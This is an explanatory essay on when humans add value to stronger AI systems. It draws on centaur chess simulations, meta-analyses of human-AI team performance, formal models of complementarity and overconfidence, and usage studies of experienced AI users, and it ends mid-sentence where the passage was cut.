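Real games rarely show whether a team's good move came from the person or the program. Shoresh and Loewenstein avoided this problem by simulating both partners. Maia, which learned chess by imitating human games, stood in for the person and played at the level of a strong club player. Leela, which learned entirely by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, was the program. Neither looked ahead, so each suggested the move that seemed best in the current position. The team played the move if they agreed, and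 a manager picked between their suggestions if they didn't.

The researchers first paired Maia with a version of Leela that was about as strong. Each team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, once with each colour from each of 500 starting positions. A win counted as one point and a draw as half a point.

| Who chose when the partners disagreed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (Leela alone) | 0.35 |
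| Nobody (Maia alone) | 0.40 |
| Expert manager, looking one move ahead | 0.48 |
| Expert manager, best result | 0.50 |
| Trained manager | 0.54 |
| Oracle | 0.80 |

The expert manager was a newer version of Stockfish, which evaluated both suggestions and chose the one it rated higher. At its strongest setting, it would have scored 0.94 by playing its own moves. But making it stronger barely improved its performance as a manager.

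Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to the "curse of knowledge", meaning that experts overestimate what less capable people can do. The expert judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. It might choose a sacrifice that wins only with five exact follow-up moves that neither Maia nor Leela would find. A human expert could make the same mistake by approving an ambitious plan that the team can't carry out.

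The trained manager started with no knowledge of chess. It was given only the position, not the suggested moves, and learned from the results of games which partner to rely on. When the researchers looked inside its neural network, they found that it had learned something about chess, because it focused more on pieces than on empty squares, and more on pieces under attack. But it did not focus especially on the moves that Maia and Leela suggested. It seems to have learned which partner was more reliable in which kinds of position.

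The pattern was complicated, which may make it hard for a person to learn. The researchers tested features that a chess player would understand, such as the number of pieces left and how freely the king could move, and none had much effect by itself. A manager trained to use a simple weighted sum of these features chose the same partner every time. A deep neural network using the same features did better than Maia alone, scoring 0.47. So there was no simple rule like "trust the person in quiet positions", although researchers had found differences of roughly that kind between people and much older programs.

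### Useful moves that nobody can find

Whenever the partners disagreed, the oracle played out the game after each move against a perfect copy of the opponent, then chose the move with the better result. Nobody could do this in a real game, but Shoresh and Loewenstein included the oracle to estimate how much a team could gain from choosing perfectly between its members' moves.

The oracle's score of 0.80 probably overstates how much the partners knew. Suppose they disagree once per game, and each suggestion has an independent 50% chance of leading to a win. Someone who could see both outcomes in advance would win 75% of the time, since only one of the two moves has to work. The team would gain this way even if the partners were equally good at everything. Pairing Leela with a second self-taught program would help show how much of the oracle's gain came from combining human and machine styles.

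The researchers then paired the same Maia with three successively stronger versions of Leela, adjusting the opponent so that Leela alone scored about 0.5. The expert and the trained manager both still improved on Leela alone at the first level of inequality, but neither did at the next two. The oracle still did much better than Leela alone, even in the most unequal team, though it only occasionally chose Maia's move in these teams. Maia seems to have made a few suggestions that mattered a lot, but the expert and the trained manager couldn't pick them out.

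Improving on the stronger partner's choices gets harder as the gap between the partners grows. Suppose two partners disagree about 1,000 moves, exactly one of them is right each time, and a manager can tell which with 90% accuracy. If the weaker partner is right 450 times, the manager rightly sides with it 405 times and wrongly 55 times, so the team makes 350 more good choices than it would by always following the stronger partner. If the weaker partner is right only 20 times, the same manager accepts 18 of its good moves but also 98 bad ones. The team then makes 80 fewer good choices than it would by ignoring the weaker partner.

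In the second case, the manager would help only if it rejected more than 98% of the weaker partner's bad moves, or if good moves helped much more than bad moves hurt. For example, if each good move helped ten times as much as each bad move hurt, finding 18 good moves would easily make up for 98 bad ones. It therefore matters a lot which decisions people check, as well as how good they are at checking.

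An experiment in Go, cited by Shoresh and Loewenstein, also suggests that weaker players can have knowledge a superhuman program lacks. Researchers trained a program to beat a superhuman one, and it succeeded by exploiting the stronger program's blind spots, even though people could beat it easily. But the researchers needed a specially trained opponent to find those blind spots, and a person playing alongside the superhuman program might never have noticed them.

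The simulation also left out much of what real centaurs did, and it didn't test any people. Maia and Leela couldn't discuss a position, and the manager could only pick one of two moves. Morrow questioned his engine, gave it new ideas and changed his mind. Such exchanges might recover some of the gain that the simulated managers missed, and Shoresh and Loewenstein acknowledge that the original teams probably used more sophisticated methods.

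### How far the comparison goes

The rules of chess set the goal for both partners, but in most work someone has to decide what a good result would be. An AI might be better than an architect at every part of designing a house and still need the family to choose between a larger kitchen and a larger garden. People could therefore contribute to the work even if the AI needed no help with the design.

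Both partners in a chess team also see the whole board, whereas people at work often know things that the AI doesn't, such as that an important customer is about to retire. This advantage doesn't depend on being cleverer than the AI, so it could survive a very large capability gap. But once someone has told the AI about the customer, the AI may be the better judge of what to do, and companies are likely to give AI systems access to more and more of what their employees know.

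In another way, chess is unusually favorable to human-AI teams, because every game has a clear result and players can find out whether their ideas are working. Even so, it is hard to tell from hundreds of games when people stopped improving on the engines. Outside chess, people could easily keep overruling a better system for years after they stopped helping. A manager who overrules an AI's choice of job candidate, for example, will probably never learn how the rejected candidate would have done.

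Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that people can shift to other tasks as programs improve, so the human contribution doesn't necessarily disappear. They describe a "dynamic complementarity boundary" that separates decisions a team makes better than either partner alone from decisions the stronger partner makes at least as well by itself. As engines took over calculation and then judgment, people became more useful for choosing, configuring and directing them. In other fields, people might move on to setting objectives, handling exceptions and deciding how to use AI.

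This interpretation fits the history of chess better than a story of simple success or failure, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested it systematically. Of the 84 groups of recent chess studies they reviewed, only seven evaluated synergy or complementarity between people and AI. Those seven may include studies in which AI helped people play better but the team did not beat the AI alone. None of the seven involved a language model, the kind of AI that most people now work with.

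The boundary between human and machine work can also move again. Chess players went from suggesting moves to choosing between engines, and then a program, the trained manager, learned to choose between them by looking at results. Setting objectives may be a more lasting role for people, because a program can't learn from results alone which ones people want.

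## What people add to a stronger AI: experiments and models

Chess has unusually clear rules, but researchers have also tested human-AI teams on tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, writing text and reading medical scans. On average, people do better with AI than without it, but the team does worse than its better member would have done alone. Theoretical models help explain why, and suggest that a larger gap in ability doesn't automatically make people useless. How much people add depends largely on whether they know things the AI doesn't and whether they judge its ability realistically.

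### What hundreds of experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The teams beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would do better than about 74% of people working alone. But the teams scored 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39) below whichever member did better alone. If only the score mattered, it would usually have been better to let that member do the task alone.

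Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) published an update that covers only generative AI. AI agents search for papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers, repeating the process as new studies appear. The October version has 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Augmentation was 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came with a measurement of the AI alone, and synergy for those was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18).

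The change from −0.23 to −0.35 is only weak evidence that people add less as AI improves. A difference of that size could easily be chance, the two analyses cover different tasks, and the loss shrinks to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. A small part of the loss may also be statistical, because picking the higher of two noisy scores slightly overstates the better member's ability. The update does show that the general pattern wasn't limited to older AI.

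### When the person is the stronger partner

In the 2024 analysis, human-AI teams outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

People still gained more from AI when it was the stronger partner, and the update found the same. A person working with AI can do much better than they would alone, even when the pair does worse than the AI would alone.

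Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same kind of participants, the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They hypothesize that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust the AI, which fits these results. If the person's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of them would be right about 95% of the bird images and 88% of the hotel reviews. The team came close to that on the images but scored 69% on the reviews. However, people who are right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question are mostly guessing, so many of their correct answers were probably lucky, and nobody could have known to follow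 them.

These comparisons are between different tasks, so they don't show what happens on a single task as the AI improves, which would be better evidence about a growing gap. People may be ahead of AI on some tasks because they have information it lacks, and that information could remain useful after the AI overtakes them.

The type of work also mattered. In the 2024 analysis, teams lost 0.27 when they had to choose between fixed options and gained 0.19 when they created something, although the gain could have been chance. Creating something often combines an idea with a lot of routine work, so the person and the AI can do different parts. But in more than 95% of the systems analyzed, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, so they could overrule the AI even where it was clearly better.

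Dividing the work between the person and the AI might avoid that problem. Only three of the 2024 experiments assigned them separate parts in advance, and the average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to mean much. In the update, division of labour was associated with more augmentation and more synergy. This is plausible, but researchers may simply have divided the tasks that were easiest to divide. The update also tested many such characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and its synergy result would turn up by chance about once in 32 tests.

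Explanations from the AI made no clear difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with more augmentation in the update. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2024 experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and tentatively suggest that explanations may help only people who can find out whether the AI was right.

The averages are a poor guide to any particular job, because about 94% of the variation in the update's synergy results reflects real differences between experiments. Smaller experiments also reported more augmentation, so the average of 0.53 may be too high. Neither analysis covers jobs that a person and an AI can only do together, which is where joint work would look best.

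The update also relies on AI agents to read the papers correctly. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from a different company check another 30. Its decisions matched the agents' for 90% of abstracts and 83% of full papers, and it found no wrong numbers in the extracted results. This is reassuring, but finding no errors in 30 papers doesn't rule out errors in up to one paper in ten, and two AI models may misread a paper in the same way.

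### When overruling a better AI helps

A team can beat a more accurate AI only by overruling it, so the overrulings have to be right more often than wrong. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this into exact conditions for a decision with two possible answers. If the team always accepts an answer that both partners give, synergy requires two things:

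- When the team sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more than half the time.
- When the team sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more than half the time.

Together, these conditions are also enough to guarantee synergy. If the AI is more accurate overall, the team only has to meet the condition about siding with the person, because the other one then follows. The team's advantage over the AI is:

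team accuracy − AI accuracy = share of cases where the person rightly overrules the AI − share where the person wrongly overrules it

If a person corrects 5 of an AI's wrong answers but overrules 10 of its right ones, the score falls from 85 to 80, as in the example at the start.

A manager can't tell from overall accuracy whether a team will meet these conditions. In that example, the AI scored 85, the person scored 70, and a perfect choice between them would have scored 94. But they could have had the same scores even if the person had also missed all 15 questions the AI got wrong. In that case, overruling the AI would always have been a mistake. A manager who knew only the two scores could do no better than to always follow the AI.

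Kenny Peng, Nikhil Garg and Jon Kleinberg proved a general version of this in 2025. As Campagner and colleagues summarise it, a rule that combines two judgments using only the partners' overall accuracies generally can't achieve synergy. The team also needs information about the particular case, such as how confident each partner is or whether the AI tends to fail on similar cases.

Campagner and colleagues checked their conditions against seven studies of medical diagnosis. Clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. The last column, which follows from the counts they publish, shows how often clinicians were right when they stuck to their own answer against the AI's:

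| Diagnosis | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Overrulings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rhythm (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Gut bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Knee injuries (MRI) | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal fractures (X-ray) | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

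The teams did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone in the three studies where clinicians were right most of the times they overruled the AI. On their own, clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI in those three studies and less accurate in the other four, so the results match the 2024 meta-analysis.

Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that clinicians in the four unsuccessful studies were mostly too attached to their first answer, and would have done better by listening to the AI more. When they had started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they still kept their own answer 59% to 84% of the time. Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a much better AI discourages people from correcting it. But clinicians who had started with the right answer kept it about 85% to 91% of the time when the AI was wrong.

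In the spinal and colorectal studies, clinicians whose answer was wrong kept it only about 20% of the time when the AI gave them correct advice. Those were the only two studies that used a real AI tool. In the other five, researchers simulated the AI, and its mistakes may not have followed any pattern clinicians could recognise.

### Evidence the AI doesn't have

A person can be much less accurate than an AI and still help if they have different evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, provide a way to measure this. They define the value of information, v, as how much it reduces a decision-maker's expected loss when used as well as possible. The value of an AI's information, A, to someone who already has their own information, H, is:

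v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

Here v(A, H) is the value of both sets of information together. If an AI mostly provides information an expert already has, v(A | H) is close to zero, however accurate the AI is. The person's actual gain is v(A | H) minus what they lose by using the AI's information badly. If that loss is larger than v(A | H), the person does worse with the AI than without it.

Swapping the letters gives what a person could add to an AI:

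v(H | A) = v(A, H) − v(A)

Suppose one in 1,000 patients has a disease. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and each wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from either alone means a 6.5% chance of disease, because healthy patients far outnumber sick ones. If both flag the same patient, the chance is 83%. A hospital that treats patients only when disease is more likely than not would therefore treat those flagged by both, but not those flagged by just one.

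The doctor could still help if the AI became far better. If the AI caught 95% of cases and wrongly flagged only 0.2% of healthy patients, a patient it flagged would have a 32% chance of disease. If the same doctor as before also flagged that patient, the chance would rise to 97%. This assumes that the doctor and the AI make unrelated mistakes. If they tend to misread the same scans, the doctor's agreement would add much less.

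Amin and colleagues also model what happens as an AI gathers more evidence. The table uses their formulas to show how much a person reduces an AI's expected squared error when the two estimate an uncertain quantity, assuming that the person's evidence is worth as much as the background knowledge everyone starts with. Shared evidence is the portion of the AI's evidence that the person also has.

| AI's evidence compared with the person's | None shared | A quarter shared, combined perfectly | A quarter shared, but the person counts it twice |
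|---|---|---|---|
| The same amount | 33% | 23% | 22% |
| Twice as much | 25% | 9% | 6% |
| Three times as much | 20% | 2% | −4% |

As the gap grows, the person's usefulness falls in every column, but it falls much faster when the person and the AI share evidence. In the bottom row, if the person also has a quarter of the AI's evidence, the AI already has three-quarters of what the person knows.

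In the last column, the person treats the AI's advice as if it were entirely independent of what they already know. For example, a doctor might see an abnormal blood test, learn that the AI also suspects disease, and become more confident without realising that the AI relied on the same test. Economists call this correlation neglect, and in the bottom row it turns the person's small contribution into a loss.

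If people keep making this mistake, a strong enough AI will always do better alone. On the table's assumptions, that happens when the AI has about 2.6 times as much evidence as the person. If only a tenth of its evidence were shared, the AI would need 5.7 times as much evidence as the person. If more than half were shared, a weak AI would make the person less accurate than they were alone, and if more than three-quarters were shared, the team would never be the best choice. A person who combined the evidence perfectly would always add something, though it might be too little to justify their time.

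This is a simplified model, but it suggests that people are most likely to remain useful where they have information the AI lacks. If developers improve an AI by extracting more from the same records, the share of its evidence that people already have should stay roughly constant. People will still have whatever isn't in those records, such as how a patient looked when walking into the room, at least until the AI can get that information too, for example from a camera.

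People might also contribute different ways of thinking about the same evidence. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) compared language models with human scientists at forming and revising theories and predicting results in social science. The models did as well as individual scientists or better, but the scientists' ideas were more varied, and groups of scientists made better predictions on some questions. A company that keeps one person to review an AI's work would lose most of that benefit.

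### How a better AI can make a team worse

People also have to decide how much effort to put into checking an AI, and that depends on how good they think it is. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who sets up projects, lets an AI attempt them and then reviews the results. The AI succeeds alone with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where s is its scale and α is how well scale translates into success at this kind of work. If it fails, the worker fixes the project with probability 1 − e^(−t), where t is the time spent on review. In C hours, with t₀ hours to set up each project, the expected number of successful projects is:

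(1 − e^(−αs − t)) × C / (t + t₀)

More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker chooses the amount of review that seems best, but may have the wrong idea of α. Suppose the worker has 100 hours, each project takes an hour to set up, and an hour of review would fix about 63% of failures. The worker believes α is twice its true value. The company then replaces the AI with a better one:

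| | Old AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's success rate alone | 20% | 30% |
| Success rate the worker expects from the AI | 36% | 51% |
| Review time per project | 27 minutes | None |
| Projects attempted | 69 | 100 |
| Successful projects | 33.8 | 30.0 |
| Successful projects if the worker judged the AI correctly | 35.6 | 38.5 |

The better AI reduces the number of successful projects because the worker stops reviewing its work. The worker expects 51 successes and gets 30, fewer than the 31.8 they could have managed without AI. A worker who judged both AIs correctly would have reviewed each project for about 49 minutes with the old AI and 36 minutes with the better one, and would have benefited from the change.

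Underestimating the AI does less damage in this model. The worker spends too long on review, so the team still improves as the AI does, but more slowly. Overestimating the AI causes the team's performance to decline only if the error is large enough, and only temporarily. In the example, the team recovers once the AI succeeds alone about 34% of the time. At 50%, even a worker who judged the AI correctly would stop reviewing its work, so overconfidence would no longer do any harm.

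That last result holds only if failed projects waste time but do no other harm. Qi and Wang mention the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, whom a court sanctioned for submitting citations that an AI had invented. When a failure can do that much harm, review remains worthwhile even with a much better AI, so overconfidence remains harmful.

The model doesn't show how often people make this mistake, but they clearly can misjudge how much AI helps them. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 trial in which METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for tasks done by experienced software developers. The developers expected the tools to make them more than 20% faster. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards the developers still thought they had saved time. Amin and colleagues cite 2019 work by Gagan Bansal and others showing that an update can make an AI more accurate but make the human-AI team less accurate,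 because people rely on the AI too much.

More experience may not correct these beliefs. New models arrive before people have learned how good the old ones were, and an AI's success at one task is weak evidence of how well it will do another. People often find out whether the AI was right only when they follow its advice. Some employers also judge staff by how much they use AI, which gives people a reason to act as if it were better than it is.

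### Comparative advantage

Economists have a more general argument that people could remain useful even to an AI that is better at everything. It depends on comparative advantage, which means being able to do a task while giving up less of something else than the other party would.

Suppose a company can run an AI system for ten hours a day. In an hour, the AI can check 60 reports or handle 6 customer calls, while an employee can check 1 report or handle 2 calls. The AI is faster at both, but in the time each spends on a call, the AI could check ten reports and the employee only half of one. If the employee spends an eight-hour day taking 16 calls instead of checking eight reports, the AI saves two hours and 40 minutes and can check 160 more reports.

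This works because the company has only ten hours of AI time. If it can rent more, it will compare the employee's wages with the rent. The employee's day replaces two hours and 40 minutes of AI time, which is worth $800 at $300 an hour but only $8 at $3 an hour. The most the company would pay for an hour of the employee's time is:

maximum wage = price of an hour of AI time × (employee's calls per hour / AI's calls per hour)

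Here, that is a third of the price of AI time. If the AI learned to handle 30 calls an hour, the fraction would fall to a fifteenth. By comparative advantage, the employee should still take the calls, but at some point the wage would be too low to live on.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point with a model of firms that can employ both people and AI. People can remain cost-effective alongside a better AI if their wages reflect their relative productivity and the price of computing power, but only while those wages are better than what people could get elsewhere. In the model, even an AI with roughly average human ability can lower wages without reducing employment, so the change could look harmless from employment figures alone.

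The argument also assumes that people and AI can easily trade tasks. Suppose an employee can do one step of a job five minutes faster than an AI, but the AI does the steps before and after it. If handing the work over and back takes ten minutes, it's quicker to let the AI do that step too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that it can be cheapest to give a step to AI no matter how much better a person is at it, depending on the neighbouring steps.

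People's comparative advantage can also move or shrink. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that it will shrink to physical work and work whose results are hard to measure, and calls even those advantages precarious. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models people who stop practising a skill that AI has taken over and spend the time on another. In the model, their overall ability rises slightly at first, but they lose both skills once AI can do both tasks. The paper therefore describes comparative advantage as only a "temporary buffer".

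Even a secure, well-paid role might give people little influence. The employee who handles calls makes the company more productive but has no say in what the AI concludes from the reports. A company could employ thousands of people this way even if none of them could notice or correct the AI's mistakes.

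## Whether working with AI is a separate skill that lasts

Someone who can't notice or correct an AI's mistakes today might be able to learn. Some people think everyone should start practising now, before AI gets much stronger. They argue that working with AI is a real skill that takes a long time to learn, and that learning it is easier while people can still check the AI's answers. An accountant can find out how an AI goes wrong by giving it last year's accounts, which she has already corrected. Once AI is better than every accountant, nobody will be able to tell her which of her corrections were wrong.

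Others expect this practice to go out of date. Much of what people learn about an AI system, such as how to phrase a request or which answers to double-check, may be useless once the developer replaces that system. AI systems may also get better at working with people by asking what they want and pointing out what might be wrong, until using them takes no special skill.

Early practice will help only if working with AI takes skill beyond being good at the task, that skill improves with practice, and enough of it still applies when the model changes. The evidence is strongest for the first condition and weaker for each one after it.

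### Solo and collaborative ability

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, looked for a separate skill among 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able people are and how hard questions are from the same set of answers. In its simplest form:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

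This is the Elo formula on another scale, with the question as the opponent. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

Their model gives each person one ability for working alone and another for working with AI. Suppose a question has a difficulty of 1. Maria's solo ability is 1 and her collaborative ability is 2, so her chance of answering correctly rises from 50% to 73% when she uses AI. Tom's solo ability is 0 and his collaborative ability is 2.5, so his chance rises from 27% to 82%. If AI added the same amount to everyone's ability, Tom could never overtake Maria.

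In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) found that a model predicted answers it hadn't seen considerably better when it gave each person separate abilities for working alone and working with AI. The improvement was 50.9 on a standard measure of predictive accuracy, five times its standard error. The two abilities are therefore distinct, but they can still be related. People who did well alone also did best with AI, although those who did less well alone gained the most from it.

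People scored 29 percentage points higher with GPT-4o than alone, and 23 points higher with Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. Riedl and Weidmann call this gain synergy, but it is augmentation because they measure it against people working alone.

To check whether people gained just by copying the AI, Riedl and Rosas looked at the questions the AI couldn't answer by itself. People still did better on these with AI than without it. The estimated effect was 0.80, which more than doubles the odds of a correct answer if the scale is log odds, as it usually is in these models. The people who gained most on questions the AI could answer also tended to gain most on the ones it couldn't, with a correlation of 0.80. Copying alone wouldn't produce this pattern, though an AI that failed a question by itself may sometimes have got it right in conversation.

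Perspective-taking, the ability to work out what someone else knows and adapt to it, distinguished the good collaborators. Someone good at this might tell the AI which approach they have already tried, because they realise it doesn't have that information. People with more of this ability did better with AI but no better alone. A person's perspective-taking also varied from moment to moment, and the quality of the AI's responses varied with it.

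Riedl and Rosas also say that AI gives no benefit to people with no perspective-taking ability. Their estimate of the benefit for such people is close to zero, but its 95% interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70. This claim is much weaker than the others because the interval includes a benefit almost as large as the one on questions the AI couldn't answer.

### The same players with and without engines

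Chess provides a longer record of the same people working with and without AI. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, followed 112 players through ordinary chess, centaur chess and engine chess. In engine chess, a person chooses an engine and adjusts its settings, then the engine plays alone.

In ordinary games, an extra 183 rating points raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. In centaur games, the player's own rating made almost no difference, but players whose earlier centaur results were one standard deviation better were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win. The number of centaur games a player had played didn't predict results, so their record wasn't just a measure of experience.

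The players had an average rating of about 1,800 and used engines rated about 3,155. Human and engine ratings are only roughly comparable, but if we take them literally, an average player would score about one point in 2,400 games against an engine that strong. Players still differed in how well they used the engines, which is probably the best evidence that skill at working with AI can matter when the capability gap is huge. However, their opponents also had engines, so the better players may just have done less harm than their opponents when they interfered with the engines' play.

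Krakowski and colleagues also tested whether skill at playing with AI was related to ordinary chess skill. When a player's ordinary rating changed, their centaur performance didn't change with it. Engine chess showed a weak negative relationship, but it came from only 84 games and could be due to chance. The test compares each player with themselves at other times, and experienced players' ratings don't usually change much, so it could miss a real connection between the two skills.

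Draws were more common when engines played a larger part in the game, making up 39% of ordinary games, 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games. But skill with engines still mattered in engine chess. In a sample of 122 games, a player whose engine-chess record was one standard deviation better was 8.4 percentage points less likely to lose.

### Three ways to forecast with AI

A small study of forecasting suggests what the skill might look like outside chess. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, asked people in Berkeley to predict the outcomes of events on Polymarket, an online prediction market. The participants worked in teams of three, some with AI and some without, but each person entered their own forecasts.

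Ming scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. With scores multiplied by 100, a forecast of 80% scores 4 if the event happens and 64 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 25.

After the forecasts, Ming sorted the people with AI into three groups according to how they had used it:

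| Who made the forecasts | Number of people | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Automators, who adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Validators, who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Cyborgs, who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket | – | 3.5 |

The Validators did worse than if they had answered 50% to everything. The Cyborgs did better than even the best AI models, which scored 4.6. If we average everyone who used AI, the score is 13.6, hardly better than people without it, so an experiment that reported only the average would have missed all of this. (Ming says the Cyborgs matched or beat the market, but on average they did slightly worse.)

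Among people who used AI, those who were better at perspective-taking got better results, as in Riedl and Weidmann's data. General cognitive ability didn't predict better results with AI, although it clearly helped people who worked alone. But the Cyborgs scored much higher than the other AI users on both of Ming's tests of cognitive ability, so that ability may still help people work as the Cyborgs do.

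These results are very preliminary. The nine people may have come from as few as three teams, and teammates influence one another, so they provide less evidence than nine people working separately. Nobody was assigned a style, so reasoning back and forth with the AI might lead to accurate forecasts, or good forecasters might prefer to work that way. Ming calls the study a pilot and is preparing a larger one.

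The case for a separate skill is fairly good, because it showed up in two quite different settings, chess and reasoning problems. But people presumably learn perspective-taking mostly from dealing with one another, so its importance doesn't show that using AI makes anyone better at it.

### Learning from feedback

Most experiments on human-AI teams give people little chance to improve. Berger and colleagues found that the typical study in the 2024 meta-analysis had one session of about 30 trials and no practice. Participants found out whether their answers were right in only 10 of the 74 studies.

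When people saw the AI's explanations without this feedback, teams scored 0.31 standard deviations below their better member, but when people got both, teams scored 0.30 above. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

It makes sense that explanations and feedback would work best together. Suppose an AI identifies birds and highlights the part of the photo it relied on. Someone who finds out the right answer each time could notice that the AI is usually wrong when it highlights the background. Without feedback, the highlighting may just make a wrong answer look well reasoned. Someone who got only the feedback would know the AI had made a mistake but not how to anticipate the next one.

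This isn't yet good evidence that feedback causes better teamwork. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so Berger and colleagues had to compare different experiments. Those with feedback may have used tasks that were easier to learn, or an AI with more obvious weaknesses. The pattern remained when they allowed for each of the other characteristics recorded in the 2024 analysis, but only 24 of the 370 effect sizes came from studies with both feedback and explanations.

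What people learn also matters. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had trial-by-trial data, participants learned to follow a better AI when they had useful information about it. Learning to follow the AI improves a team that overrules it too often, but someone who learned only that would never do better than the AI alone.

Practice doesn't always make an AI's help more useful, either. The Google DeepMind fact-checkers benefited less from the AI's evidence after they had practised. A randomised trial could test this by training half its participants with feedback for several weeks, then testing everyone on new cases without feedback. It would have to measure how often people rightly overruled the AI, as well as the human-AI team's score.

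Changing the AI might encourage good habits without training users. Ming gave another 30 people a model that asked questions and refused to give answers. Nine of them worked as Cyborgs, compared with nine of the 42 people who used ordinary models, but that difference could easily be due to chance. People who would probably have copied an ordinary model did about as badly as people without AI. Participants rated their satisfaction at about 1 or 2 out of 10.

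### Experienced users

Usage data cover far more people and much longer periods than these experiments. Anthropic's Economic Index report *Learning curves* (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. Experienced users' conversations were about five percentage points more likely to succeed. The difference was about three points among people doing the same kind of task, and about four after also adjusting for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work.

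Experienced users also went back and forth with Claude more and were less likely to hand over a whole task. That fits the idea that people learn to collaborate with AI through practice. But Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded, and it may have overrated the style of conversation that experienced users prefer.

Even if Claude's judgments are right, the difference could appear without anyone learning anything. Suppose half of all new users succeed 80% of the time and the other half 60%, for an average of 70%. Nobody improves, but half of the less successful group give up within six months. Two-thirds of the remaining users then belong to the more successful group, which raises the average success rate to 73%. This three-point gain is about as large as the one Anthropic found.

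The first people to sign up may also have been more technical or more curious than those who came later. Comparing people on the same task doesn't remove this difference, because two people with very different abilities can bring Claude the same spreadsheet. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and expects to separate their effects from learning as it collects more data. The best way to do this would be to follow the same people from their first week, including those who stop using Claude.

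Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude rated each user's expertise from how precisely they gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more than it corrected them. About 15% of novices' sessions ended in verified success, such as code passing its tests, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Novices gave up in 19% of sessions where something went wrong, and other users in 5% to 7%.

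The rating and the outcome come from the same transcript, which may exaggerate the connection between them. If Claude misunderstands a clear request and the session goes badly, the user may look less expert than they are.

This is also mostly expertise in the subject, which someone could have the first time they use Claude. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which rules a script must follow and notices the case it gets wrong. But in centaur chess, knowing more about chess had almost stopped helping.

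One explanation is that chess engines don't need anyone to tell them what to aim for. By contrast, in a typical Claude Code session, the user makes about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Chess may also show what happens once an AI knows so much about a subject that the user's knowledge adds little. In that case, subject expertise would lose value for the "how" decisions first, and would remain useful for deciding what to do as long as people make those decisions.

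### What survives a change of model

Some skills with AI don't last. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems raised one model's accuracy from 18% to 79%. Developers have since trained models to work through the steps without being asked, so this trick is now hardly worth knowing. Riedl and Weidmann's results are encouraging because they suggest that skill with AI doesn't depend mainly on such tricks.

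Knowing where an AI makes mistakes is more valuable than knowing a magic phrase, but it can go out of date just as quickly. Suppose an AI summarises 100 contracts and gets ten wrong, all of them among the 20 that involve foreign currencies. A lawyer has learned to check those 20 and corrects every mistake. Then a better AI arrives. It gets only five wrong, but they all involve handwritten changes, which she doesn't check:

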